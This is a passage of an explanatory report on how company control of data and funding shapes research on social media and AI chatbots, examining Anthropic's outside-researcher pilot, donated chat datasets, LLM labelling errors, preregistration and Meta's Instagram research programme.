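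A model like this can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The researchers in the model never question each other's methods, although real scientists do. In the heart drug case, for example, several researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The company in the model also knows from the start how each researcher's method will turn out. In a later model, the company had to learn from experience whom to fund, and the company still misled the field.

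Something similar could happen with AI tutors. Some researchers honestly prefer to test students while the AI is still available, and others weeks later without it. A vendor that gives data only to the first group will get more favourable papers, and their testing method may become the usual way to study tutors. A buyer who investigated each study would find no misconduct.

### How many papers have ties to a company

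Industrial selection requires companies to support some researchers much more than others. The January 2026 study of social media research by Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that companies do this. Of the 1,210 authors, only 21% had a tie to a technology company that the journals' rules would cover, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

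The study's best-known figures are percentages of papers rather than people. It found that 49% of papers had authors with ties, most of which were not mentioned in the articles. After adding editors and estimating the ties of anonymous reviewers, the team concluded that about 80% of the 295 papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie.

Those figures use a broad definition of a tie. A paper had one if, in the previous three to five years (depending on the journal), any of its authors had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or collaborated with one of their employees. The company did not have to own the platform being studied, so a study of Instagram had a tie if one of its authors had written an article with a Microsoft employee during that period.

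Counting by paper also makes ties look more common than counting by author. If one author in five has a tie, and ties are spread evenly, a paper with three authors has about a 49% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

The definition is still reasonable, because it follows the journals' disclosure rules and one author can influence a whole paper. But saying that half the papers have a tie is a much weaker claim than saying that companies paid for half of them.

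The 80% figure depends on more guesswork. The team found 194 papers with an author or editor who had ties. For the other 101, it had to estimate how many had a reviewer with ties. About 30% of the reviewers whose names were public had ties, so the chance that at least one of two reviewers did is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Applying that rate to the 101 papers brings the total to about 83%. The team's statistical method gives 80%, with a likely range of 74% to 85%. Both estimates assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who allowed journals to name them.

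The team may also have missed many ties. When it checked editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Consulting fees, gifts and shares often leave no public record. By the team's own definition, the 49% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Ties do not prove bias, and the study didn't test whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions. A researcher may have ties because the company has the only data on an important question. Some people with ties are harsh critics, as several members of the election project were. Few readers would think the study's authors lenient toward technology companies, yet they also disclose some links to the industry. One was on a project with a $50,000 grant from Meta in 2018 but received none of the money, and two belong to a research centre that has had funding from Microsoft.

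The study did find that papers with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may have preferred to support research that puts the responsibility on users. They may also have been happy to help with surveys about false headlines but nervous about revealing their algorithms, or researchers who study algorithms may not have wanted to work with them. In all three cases, the public would know less about the platforms than about their users.

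Papers with ties also received about twice as much attention, counting citations, news stories and mentions in policy documents. The study could not establish whether better data, better-known authors or the companies' publicity caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a politician who reads only the most prominent papers will see more of the research with ties.

### Working without the company's permission

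In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies control the measurements researchers need as well as some of the funding. These companies can therefore influence what the public knows by deciding who gets data, in addition to keeping their internal research quiet. In most other industries, scientists who distrust a company's research can do their own. For example, they can measure the smoke from a factory without asking its owner.

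Platform data has become harder for researchers to get over the past decade. In the mid-2010s, most platforms let researchers download large amounts of data automatically. The platforms restricted this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, partly for the good reason that outsiders had misused people's data. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers used to track popular posts. X ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

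Even researchers who keep their access may have to accept terms that affect their results. Platforms typically require them to delete their copies of any post the company has removed. This protects users who change their minds, but it also removes evidence. If a platform carried 100 hateful posts and later took down 60, a researcher who follows the rules can study only 40 and will underestimate how much hate people saw before the posts came down.

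Researchers can instead collect public posts with their own software, a practice called *scraping*. Platforms use technical barriers to make this difficult, and sometimes they sue. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech on the platform under Elon Musk's ownership. Researchers who also depend on official access might lose it if they scrape.

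Scraping shows what people post, but not what each person sees or why the algorithm chose it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this has pushed research towards users' behaviour and away from platform design. A European Union law now gives some researchers a right to ask for platform data, but that right doesn't give them a way to check the data they receive. Users of the Social Science One dataset ran into the same problem.

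Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to stop treating a huge experiment inside a platform as automatically better than a smaller study by outsiders, though they don't want academics to stop working with companies. This is good advice as long as the outsiders deal with selection bias, since unhappy people may choose to spend more time on Instagram. Outsiders can do so by running their own experiments, for example by paying some volunteers to log off for a month and comparing them with others who stay on. Such an experiment doesn't need a platform's help, and the platform cannot change what the volunteers say in a survey afterwards.

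## Studying AI conversations without depending on the company

Studies in which volunteers stop using a product for a month can show how the product affected them, but not how they used it. For a chatbot, that information is in the conversations. Outsiders can read the company's own reports about these conversations, ask users to share their chats, or use *mediated access*, in which outsiders set the questions but the company runs the analysis and returns only summaries.

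### What company reports count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published large studies of how people use their chatbots. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the sample behind Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index, a recurring report on AI and work. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard describes OpenAI's study, as does Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. *Clio* (2024), the paper on Anthropic's analysis tool, summarises one of Microsoft's studies.

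| Company | Product | Sample | How conversations get their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai and the API, through which other software uses Claude | 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 | Claude answers set questions about each transcript |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT on the Free, Plus and Pro plans | About 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 | AI classifiers label one user message from each conversation |
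| Microsoft | Bing Copilot, an AI search engine | 80,000 conversations | The study sorts them into 25 broad categories |

Readers can't safely compare results across the rows. People bring different questions to a search engine than to a general assistant, and a sample from a single week in February misses the summer holidays. Results also depend on whether a study counts conversations or messages. If nine of ten conversations are one-message questions about recipes and the tenth is a coding session with 31 messages, coding makes up 10% of the conversations but 78% of the messages. Balayn and colleagues (2026) describe the body of reports on AI use as fragmented, with reports using different methods to answer different questions.

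Companies also decide which users to leave out of their studies. OpenAI's study excluded business and education accounts, users under 18 and anyone who had not logged in, according to the United Nations University (UNU). These exclusions make sense for privacy reasons, but a school district that wants to know how its pupils use ChatGPT will learn very little from a study that left out both children and school accounts.

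Broad categories can also hide some uses of chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that people clearly have erotic conversations with chatbots, and suggests that companies may have included these in general categories such as content creation.

Some findings need careful interpretation even if every label is right. In Anthropic's Economic Index, Claude judges whether Claude succeeded, according to the January 2026 report. The March report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. This could be because people learn to use Claude better, or because those who get little out of it stop using it. If half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, new users average 70%. Once the second half quits, the average rises to 80%, although nobody has improved.

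OpenAI now publishes regularly updated usage figures, called Signals, partly to support independent scrutiny. Outsiders can use them to follow a trend, but they can't reclassify the conversations to see whether a different definition of "work" would change that trend. OpenAI's own researchers never saw the messages in their study either. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told MIT Technology Review that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what the companies report (Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*).

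### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and the evaluator METR. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. It chose groups that had expertise it lacked and that it already had good relationships with.

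The teams used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, the tool that Anthropic's own researchers use. A researcher writes a question, known as a *facet*, such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers it. The tool tallies the answers if the question has fixed options. If the question is open-ended, the tool groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The researcher receives the descriptions, the tallies and the links between them, but not the conversations.

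Each team proposed its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped put them in a form the tool could handle. The teams then tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and could revise them one last time. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations per team from April and May 2026. Anthropic used Claude.ai conversations for Stanford and Oxford, and Claude Code sessions for METR.

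All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the results may not apply to an employer considering Claude for its staff. The Claude Code sample was narrower still, because it included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Before handing anything over, its staff read every cluster description. They removed or edited any that described how users had bypassed Claude's safeguards, and told the teams why. The shares below, from Anthropic's appendix, cover only the answers to open-ended questions.

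| Team | Clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out the facet with the misworded prompt, which Anthropic withdrew entirely.

In the Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic removed the conversations that did not comply with its usage policies, which were fewer than 5% of the total. Readers would conclude that the data contain no misuse, but Anthropic says it left most of the misuse in and removed only the workarounds. The difference matters to anyone who wants to study misuse, and they can check for themselves because Anthropic has published the exact outputs the teams received.

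The teams had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of its tool. Anthropic says the conclusions are the researchers' own.

### What the three teams found

Shao and colleagues published the Stanford results in November 2026. They asked how much was at stake in each task, and Claude sorted the tasks into four levels, rating 44% as consequential and 12% as high stakes. Legal and financial questions ranked highest. Anthropic summarized this result as showing that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks.

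That overstates it. Claude found no task to rate in 34% of the conversations, and the percentages describe only the rest:

share of all conversations = 0.66 × 56% ≈ 37%

The threshold for "consequential" is also fairly low, since a task can qualify just by affecting someone outside the user's organisation, so a cover letter might count. The result is still interesting because earlier research had suggested that people kept consequential work for themselves.

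Claude classified 72% of conversations as led by the person, with the AI assisting. People wrote more when the stakes were higher, averaging 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks and 6.5 for the most trivial ones, and were less likely to use Claude's output unchanged. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and in 79% of those the user did something to get past it.

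Oxford researchers studied how people feel while they use Claude. In the early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. The patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment looked much like those in a separate study of web browsing. However, Claude labelled both its own behaviour and the user's mood from the same transcript, so a generally friendly exchange could easily raise both ratings.

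METR wanted to know how much time coding agents save, and whether newer models save more. Anthropic chose sampling dates before and after a model's release so that METR could compare usage. The early results suggest that newer models speed people up significantly more than older ones.

The calculation depends on Claude's estimate of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR therefore tested Claude's estimates on tasks from an earlier study for which it knew the developers' actual times. The estimates correlated with the actual times, which is encouraging, but estimates can correlate perfectly and still be far too high. Suppose a task that takes an hour without AI takes 30 minutes with it. The real saving is 30 minutes, but if Claude's estimates are all double the actual times, the calculated saving will be 90 minutes.

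METR had already found a similar result in a smaller test in February. METR (2026) followed Anthropic's method for estimating time saved but used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, with transcripts from seven of its own staff. GPT-5's estimates were mostly too long, though they correlated well with 34 human estimates (0.83 on a logarithmic scale).

A constant exaggeration matters less for METR's comparison of old and new models. If Claude doubles every estimate, the apparent speed-up doubles for both models and the ratio between them stays the same. The comparison can still be inaccurate if people use the new model for different kinds of tasks and Claude exaggerates more on those.

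At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still listed the Oxford and METR write-ups as unfinished. Until they appear, the company's summary is the public's only source for the results of two of the three independent studies.

### Why wrong labels are hard to catch

Researchers who use an AI model to label conversations normally read some of them to check the labels. Nobody could do that here, and Anthropic's staff don't read the underlying conversations either when they use the tool for research.

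Labeling errors can greatly inflate a rare category. Suppose 2% of 250,000 conversations, or 5,000, involve a user in distress, and Claude correctly labels 90% of these but also wrongly labels 5% of the others as distress. The category will then contain 4,500 conversations that belong there and 12,250 that don't. Together they make up 6.7% of all conversations, more than three times the true share. A researcher who read 20 of the conversations in the category would notice the problem within minutes, but one who receives only the category's description and the 6.7% figure has no reason to doubt it.

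A bigger sample reduces random sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels. With 250,000 conversations, the margin of error from random sampling is at most about 0.2 percentage points, but a figure like Stanford's 49.7% for friction could be off by more than that if enough conversations were labeled wrongly.

The Stanford team checked Claude's labelling beforehand as far as it could. For each facet, it picked ten WildChat chats at random, labelled them by hand and compared its labels with Claude's. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, so the team rewrote its instructions until Claude's labels matched its own on all ten chats.

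This surely improved the questions, but it is weak evidence that the final labels are accurate. Ten correct answers on ten new chats would be compatible with an accuracy of only 74%, and these chats were not new, because the team had used them to fix the instructions.

The team also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat chats to see whether the labels spread across the categories. It measured the spread with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every chat lands in one category and 1 if the chats divide equally among them. Most facets scored well. The facet for the stakes of the task, for example, scored 0.75. This test can expose a question that gets the same answer every time, but it can't show that the answers are right, since a model that picked labels at random would score close to 1.

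WildChat is also an imperfect dataset for practice. Anthropic found that WildChat conversations are more casual and creative than Claude's, and that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic's own researchers deal with such problems by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside teams had the same tool but far less practice with it, and they couldn't refine their questions this way because every new attempt on real data would have needed another privacy review.

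Anthropic acknowledges the tool's weaknesses in its guidance to researchers. Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires it to. It also tends to describe small problems in strong language, and may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, but that test covered only what conversations were about. Oxford's study consists largely of judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Anthropic never validated such judgements in that way, and warns researchers not to cite the 3% figure in support of them.

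### How independent the pilot was

Anthropic gave up a good deal of control. The teams chose their own questions, and Anthropic says its technical help did not steer them towards flattering answers. It could not block a finding for being inconvenient, but its Societal Impacts team made the final decision about which data to share. Anthropic also disclosed the withdrawn facet and the misleading categories, which outsiders would probably never have discovered.

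Privacy was the main reason to withhold the conversations. To test the privacy risk of releasing summaries, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London the data it planned to publish, $1,000 of Claude credit, and two weeks to identify someone. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size. This is good evidence that a company can release such summaries safely, and it makes privacy a weaker excuse for companies that release nothing.

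The pilot did much less to reduce dependence on the company for data. Anthropic decided which customers to include, drew the samples, ran the model that labelled the conversations and removed some of the results. The teams could check their own calculations but none of those steps. Anthropic's in-house researchers were better placed to check the labels. In their study of Claude Code, they compared the model's labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed.

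Funding is a smaller concern. Anthropic paid for the runs and for some of the practice on WildChat, but that is hard to avoid when only the company can run the analysis.

Anthropic's right to review confidential information is harder to assess, because the pilot gave it little reason to use that right: totals about cover letters and legal questions contain few trade secrets. METR had a different experience that autumn, when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to say when those conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't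 weigh that evidence themselves.

Other evaluators may face similar terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Here too, the companies were worried about trade secrets.

The choice of partners may matter most in the long run. It made sense to start a difficult experiment with people Anthropic knew and trusted, but if the company keeps choosing partners that way, it risks the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner describe. Anthropic has since invited any interested researcher to fill in a form. But it found the pilot slow and expensive to run, so it will probably have to turn away most of those who respond.

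Mediated access on these terms is clearly better than company reports, because the company no longer decides what to ask or whether to publish an unwelcome answer. It protects much less against errors in the data. Academics who worked with Facebook through Social Science One could at least analyse a dataset themselves, and they still didn't notice that half of the American users were missing from it.

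### Reading chats that users share

The simplest way to avoid depending on the company is to get conversations from the people who had them. WildChat, the best-known collection, began when the Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anyone could use the chatbots after agreeing to let the institute publish their chats. The first version has 1,039,785 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A later version has several million.

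The AI Observatory tries to give a broader picture. Reuel leads it with Shayne Longpre, who recently finished a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab. Their team combined seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent, into a public platform. Guo reports that the platform covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025.

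This is a tenth the size of one team's sample in Anthropic's pilot, and it averages fewer than 500 conversations per model, many of them with models that are now outdated. Researchers could not use it to estimate how many people ask Claude for legal advice. But they can use it to compare companies under one set of definitions, which they can't do with any company's own report. They can also read the chat if a label looks odd.

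Filtering also greatly affects what researchers can learn from open data. The full version of the larger WildChat has about 4.7 million conversations, but the public version leaves out 1.54 million, or nearly a third, that count as toxic, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The public version therefore lacks much of the data needed to measure how often people use chatbots for abuse or sex. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an outside attempt to build a version of the companies' economic reports, then kept only unique chats in English, which removed 48% of the remaining conversations.

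Each of these filters is reasonable, but together they discard about 65% of the conversations. Companies filter their data too, but with WildChat anyone can restore at least the repeated and foreign-language chats and see whether the result changes.

### The biases of donated chats

People who share their chats differ from people who don't. WildChat's users had to find a page on a site for AI developers and prefer a free chatbot with no privacy to the ordinary one. Some of these users may have been automated programs. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* removed three quarters of the English chats because they contained frequently repeated phrases, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) notes traffic that looks automated.

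WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so researchers cannot be sure which conversations come from the same person. Students who share a school's connection might look like one user, and a student who also uses the chatbot at home might look like two.

Whether WildChat contains too much or too little work use depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic considers WildChat too casual to stand in for Claude conversations. But *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that 61% of WildChat's Australian conversations are about work, compared with 37% in OpenAI's worldwide Signals data. The gap may be smaller for WildChat as a whole, because its Australian users have a higher share of work conversations than its users in several other English-speaking countries. Even so, these comparisons don't support correcting WildChat on the assumption that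 it always underrepresents work.

Other projects recruit people and ask for their existing chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini from 2,626 paid American volunteers. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) uses 48,495 conversations from 2025, provided by 82 American adults. This approach avoids some of WildChat's problems, because the researchers know which chats belong to the same person, and people who hand over an old history probably weren't thinking of researchers when they wrote it. But people willing to sell a year of private conversations may not be typical either.

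Donors may also hold back the chats that matter most. If 20% of people's chats are about sensitive subjects, and people share 90% of their ordinary chats but only 30% of the sensitive ones, sensitive chats will make up just 8% of the donated data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, acknowledges this kind of bias in its 553 donated transcripts. After removing role-play and very short chats, it had 145 left. The conversations from the companion app Replika had an average of 564 turns but a median of 30 because a few were very long, so an analysis that counted by turn would mostly reflect a handful of people.

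Making donation easier would reduce some of these problems. Nicholas proposes that AI companies add an option to share data with researchers, and that lawmakers protect outsiders who build their own tools for sharing it. More donors would make the samples more representative, although people who decline would still be missing. Donated histories can also depend partly on the vendor, because a downloaded history contains only what the company's export includes. But users can compare the export with what they see on their own screens, which is a better check than any of the teams in Anthropic's pilot had.

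### After the conversation ends

Even with better access to conversations, a buyer would not know whether the product works. Shao and colleagues found that Claude did some active teaching in 67% of the conversations they assessed, but whether the users learned anything depends on what they could do the next day without it. Conversations also don't fully show whether people edit Claude's writing because, as the Stanford team notes, they may do so after they close the chat.

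Conversations also lack a comparison group. In METR's February test, the estimated time savings for its seven staff ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but METR regards these figures as upper limits. People choose tasks where they expect AI to help. An engineer who codes four times faster with AI for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much work done. People also use AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. Without AI, METR's staff would not have done three and a half of the eight finished pieces of work they examined.

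A randomised trial deals with these problems, but METR is finding trials harder to run. METR (2026) reports that when it tried to update its 2025 trial of AI coding tools, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain more from AI than those who agree, so the trial is likely to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

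One advantage of donated chats is that a student who shares them can also agree to take a test or release exam results. A researcher could then see whether students who asked for explanations did better than students who asked for answers. But keen students may ask for more explanations, and would have done better anyway. To find out what the chatbot added, the researcher would also need results from similar students who studied without it and so have no chats to donate.

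## Safeguards on how studies are designed and reported

Most vendors will keep their own usage data, but journals, funders and buyers can limit what vendors do with it, for example by requiring a public plan before a study starts or an outside statistician at the end. These rules cost less than moving the data to someone else. Medicine has tried several of them, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

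### Preregistration and trial registries

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated record of a study's hypotheses and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. Researchers testing an AI reading tutor might name the district's spring reading test as the main outcome and commit to counting every student offered the tutor. The vendor could not then measure ten outcomes and present the best one as the main outcome.

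A *trial registry* is a public list of such plans. If every trial has to be on it, outsiders can count the trials that never led to a paper and see which planned results researchers have not yet reported. For example, the Khanmigo trial's registration lists the state maths test as a main outcome, so readers would notice if that result never appeared.

The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all of the later ones had. The share that found a significant benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% in the earlier trials to 8% in the later ones.

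Some of the fall could reflect a change in what the trials measured. Many of the earlier ones judged a treatment by blood pressure or the state of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival. Sorting the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables by type of outcome gives a rough check:

| Main outcome | Trials showing benefit, before 2000 | Trials showing benefit, 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks or other illness | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
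| Measurements such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The fall is just as steep among the trials that counted deaths and illness, so the change in outcomes can't explain most of it.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results and reported a success in almost half of these trials, which is not far from the 57% success rate of the earlier trials.

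This is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. They had few trials, and other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The heart institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.

The study counts a trial as registered if it was registered before publication. Of the 25 later trials, 12 were first funded before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they must have registered partway through. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but nobody can say how much. The study also covers only government-funded trials, and Kaplan and Irvin warn that its conclusions may not apply to trials that companies run.

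A study plan does little good if nobody compares it with the finished paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Disclosing departures is better, but it can leave readers with many to judge. One paper from the 2020 election project listed three dozen, any of which may have had a good reason but could also have hidden an unwelcome result.

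Journals that publish research on technology rarely require registration, and they often waive the usual requirement for ethics board approval when a company ran the experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to end that exemption, partly because the boards' records would show how many studies companies start and never publish. Researchers used the records of Danish ethics committees to read the plans of 44 drug company trials.

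A vendor keeps most of its influence over the data even when a study is perfectly registered. It can register an unfair comparison, or a definition of "active user" that suits its product, and then follow the plan exactly.

### The first look

Preregistration also depends on nobody having seen the results yet. In a drug trial this is usually true, because the patients have not yet taken the drug. An AI vendor, however, may have had the relevant records on its servers for a year. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this a "first look" and warn that a company could use it to change or abandon a study before outsiders hear of it.

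Suppose an AI tutor has no effect, and the vendor already holds a year of usage data and test scores. It tries 20 analyses, combining four definitions of an active user with five outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If the analyses were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Suppose a vendor already holds the data and tries 20 analyses before registering a study. If the product has no effect and each analysis has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% when the analyses are independent. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower. If none works, the vendor registers nothing. If one works, the vendor registers it and runs it again on the same data, so the registered study is certain to succeed. A reader who trusts the date on the plan will think the chance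 of a false success was only 2.5%.

The date a plan was registered means little unless readers also know when the data were collected. Registration is a much stronger safeguard if the outcome data do not exist yet, for instance because students will take the test the following spring. If the data already exist, the vendor would have to prove that nobody had looked at them, which is nearly impossible when its staff use the same records every day to run the product.

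The usual standards can favour the company. Outside researchers often have only existing data, and some supporters of preregistration think it is unsuitable for such data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues fear that journals will dismiss these researchers' work as exploratory while accepting a company's preregistered study. They are right that preregistration alone shouldn't decide whether a study is accepted or dismissed.

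### Registered reports

A *registered report* goes further than preregistration. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before collecting any data, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the results whatever they are. Reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan.

Promising to publish a study regardless of its results removes the journals' own preference for exciting findings and gives researchers much less reason to look for them, but it does nothing about bad data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the promise may even make things worse, since an error in the data a company delivers will end up in a peer-reviewed paper.

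The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes registered reports, cites research linking these reports to more null results and higher quality. The link may be partly due to selection, because researchers who volunteer for this kind of review may already be more careful.

### Meta's Instagram programme

The Center for Open Science is now running the most relevant test of registered reports with a company's data. The programme, announced with Meta in January 2024, studies the well-being of teenagers and young adults on Instagram. According to the Center's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being*, Meta gave the Center a grant to run it, under an agreement with confidentiality provisions. The unpaid academics who choose the studies have no direct relationship with Meta.

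A study goes through these steps:

1. Researchers propose a question. The editors score the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and draw lots if too many are good enough.
2. The researchers write a full plan for peer review. Meanwhile, Meta decides whether it can supply the data they want, without seeing their names or hypotheses.
3. If the editors accept the plan, the researchers recruit their own participants and measure their well-being. Participants can allow Meta to share up to 30 days of their Instagram records at a time.
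4. Meta sends the records to a secure data centre in France, where the researchers combine them with their own data.
5. The editors and reviewers compare the final report with the plan.

This is a serious attempt to limit Meta's influence. Meta's answer to each data request is public by default once the editors accept a plan, so outsiders can see what Meta refused. The final report is public by default even if the editors reject it.

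Bak-Coleman and colleagues object mainly to what the programme leaves out. Researchers can learn how long a teenager used Instagram and how many posts she viewed, but not what was in the posts. Two girls who each spend an hour a day on the app will look the same in the data, even if one watches football and the other watches videos about extreme dieting.

Meta has information about the content teenagers see. Its internal research found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. This doesn't show whether the problems or the posts came first, but outsiders would want to study that kind of question. If such posts lowered well-being by 0.5 SD in one teenager out of ten and affected nobody else, the average effect across all teenagers would be 0.05 SD. A study without data on who saw the posts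 could easily miss it.

The organisers' reasons are also good. The Center for Open Science explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that Meta tried to balance usefulness to researchers against the privacy of participants and other users. A participant can agree to share her own records, but the friends whose posts and messages she sees have not agreed to share theirs.

The critics also slightly overstate their case when they write that the programme cannot reveal any effect of harmful content. According to the Center for Open Science, one of the studies, at Adelaide University, receives the times when participants saw a warning screen over sensitive material and when they tapped to uncover it. This signal is crude, since a dieting video, for example, may carry no warning, but researchers can also ask participants what they have been seeing.

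The first-look problem is smaller here than the critics' general argument suggests. Meta may already hold a participant's Instagram records, but it can't run the planned analysis in advance because she hasn't yet taken the well-being survey. However, Meta has studied teenagers on Instagram for years and wrote the list of data on offer, so it could have left out the most damaging data without seeing any hypotheses. There is no evidence that it did, and privacy alone could explain the list.

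The choice of topics also deserves some suspicion. One of the four permitted areas compares Instagram with other possible influences on teenagers, such as gaming, family and school. Another covers why Instagram use and well-being appear to be related, for example whether people's beliefs about social media affect the results. These questions are reasonable, but they are also convenient for Meta. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a long history of industries paying for sound research on other causes of the harm their products do.

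Errors in the data are a bigger worry. Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026) gives no warranty that the data are accurate or complete, and asks researchers to report problems within 30 days of delivery, but the gap in the Social Science One dataset went unnoticed for about a year and a half. Other academics may later reproduce each study up to three times, but they will use the same files and so repeat any errors in them. Researchers could check for such errors by asking participants for the screen-time figures their phones record and comparing those with Meta's.

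Meta also drops the records of anyone who deletes or deactivates their account before the data is delivered. Privacy justifies this exclusion, but it could introduce selection bias if the unhappiest teenagers are the ones who quit. The researchers still have the survey answers of those who quit, so they can check whether that group was doing worse than the rest.

The programme has been slow. The Center expected to invite five to seven proposals, but its *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* page lists only four studies, at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and Adelaide. In October 2026 the page still described the final reports as forthcoming. The Center also hired an independent statistician to review every plan, including some that the editors had already accepted, and will have the final analyses rerun to check them. The Center for Open Science's *Statistical Review of Stage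 1 and Stage 2 Registered Reports* concedes that the timing "isn't ideal". A late review can still catch weak plans, but its addition suggests that the original peer review was not enough. Until the results appear, nobody can judge whether the arrangement produces findings unfavourable to Meta.

### Disclosure of money and data access

Disclosure rules reveal financial ties between researchers and companies, but they don't remove any bias. Only one of the 30 earlier trials in Kaplan and Irvin's review reported such a tie. After medical editors began asking for disclosure, 28% of the later trials still had no disclosure section, but every trial that had one reported at least one consulting tie.

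Research on technology is further behind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research website names more than 1,000 people who have received its funding or fellowships. A search of a large database found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. Some of the people named may have published nothing relevant, but most academics write more than one paper, so the number looks low. Some authors acknowledged a company's money and then declared no competing interests, probably because they didn't think the money mattered.

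Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that journals ask about industry ties several times during publication, share a database of them, and retract papers whose authors conceal them. They also want authors to declare special access to data, which is more useful for studies of AI products. A school district learns more from knowing that the vendor decided which students to include, and that the researchers had no way to check, than from knowing that the vendor funded the study. A statement of who drew the sample, decided who counted as a user, held the test scores, and could delay the paper would take up a few lines.

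### Contracts that deny the vendor a veto

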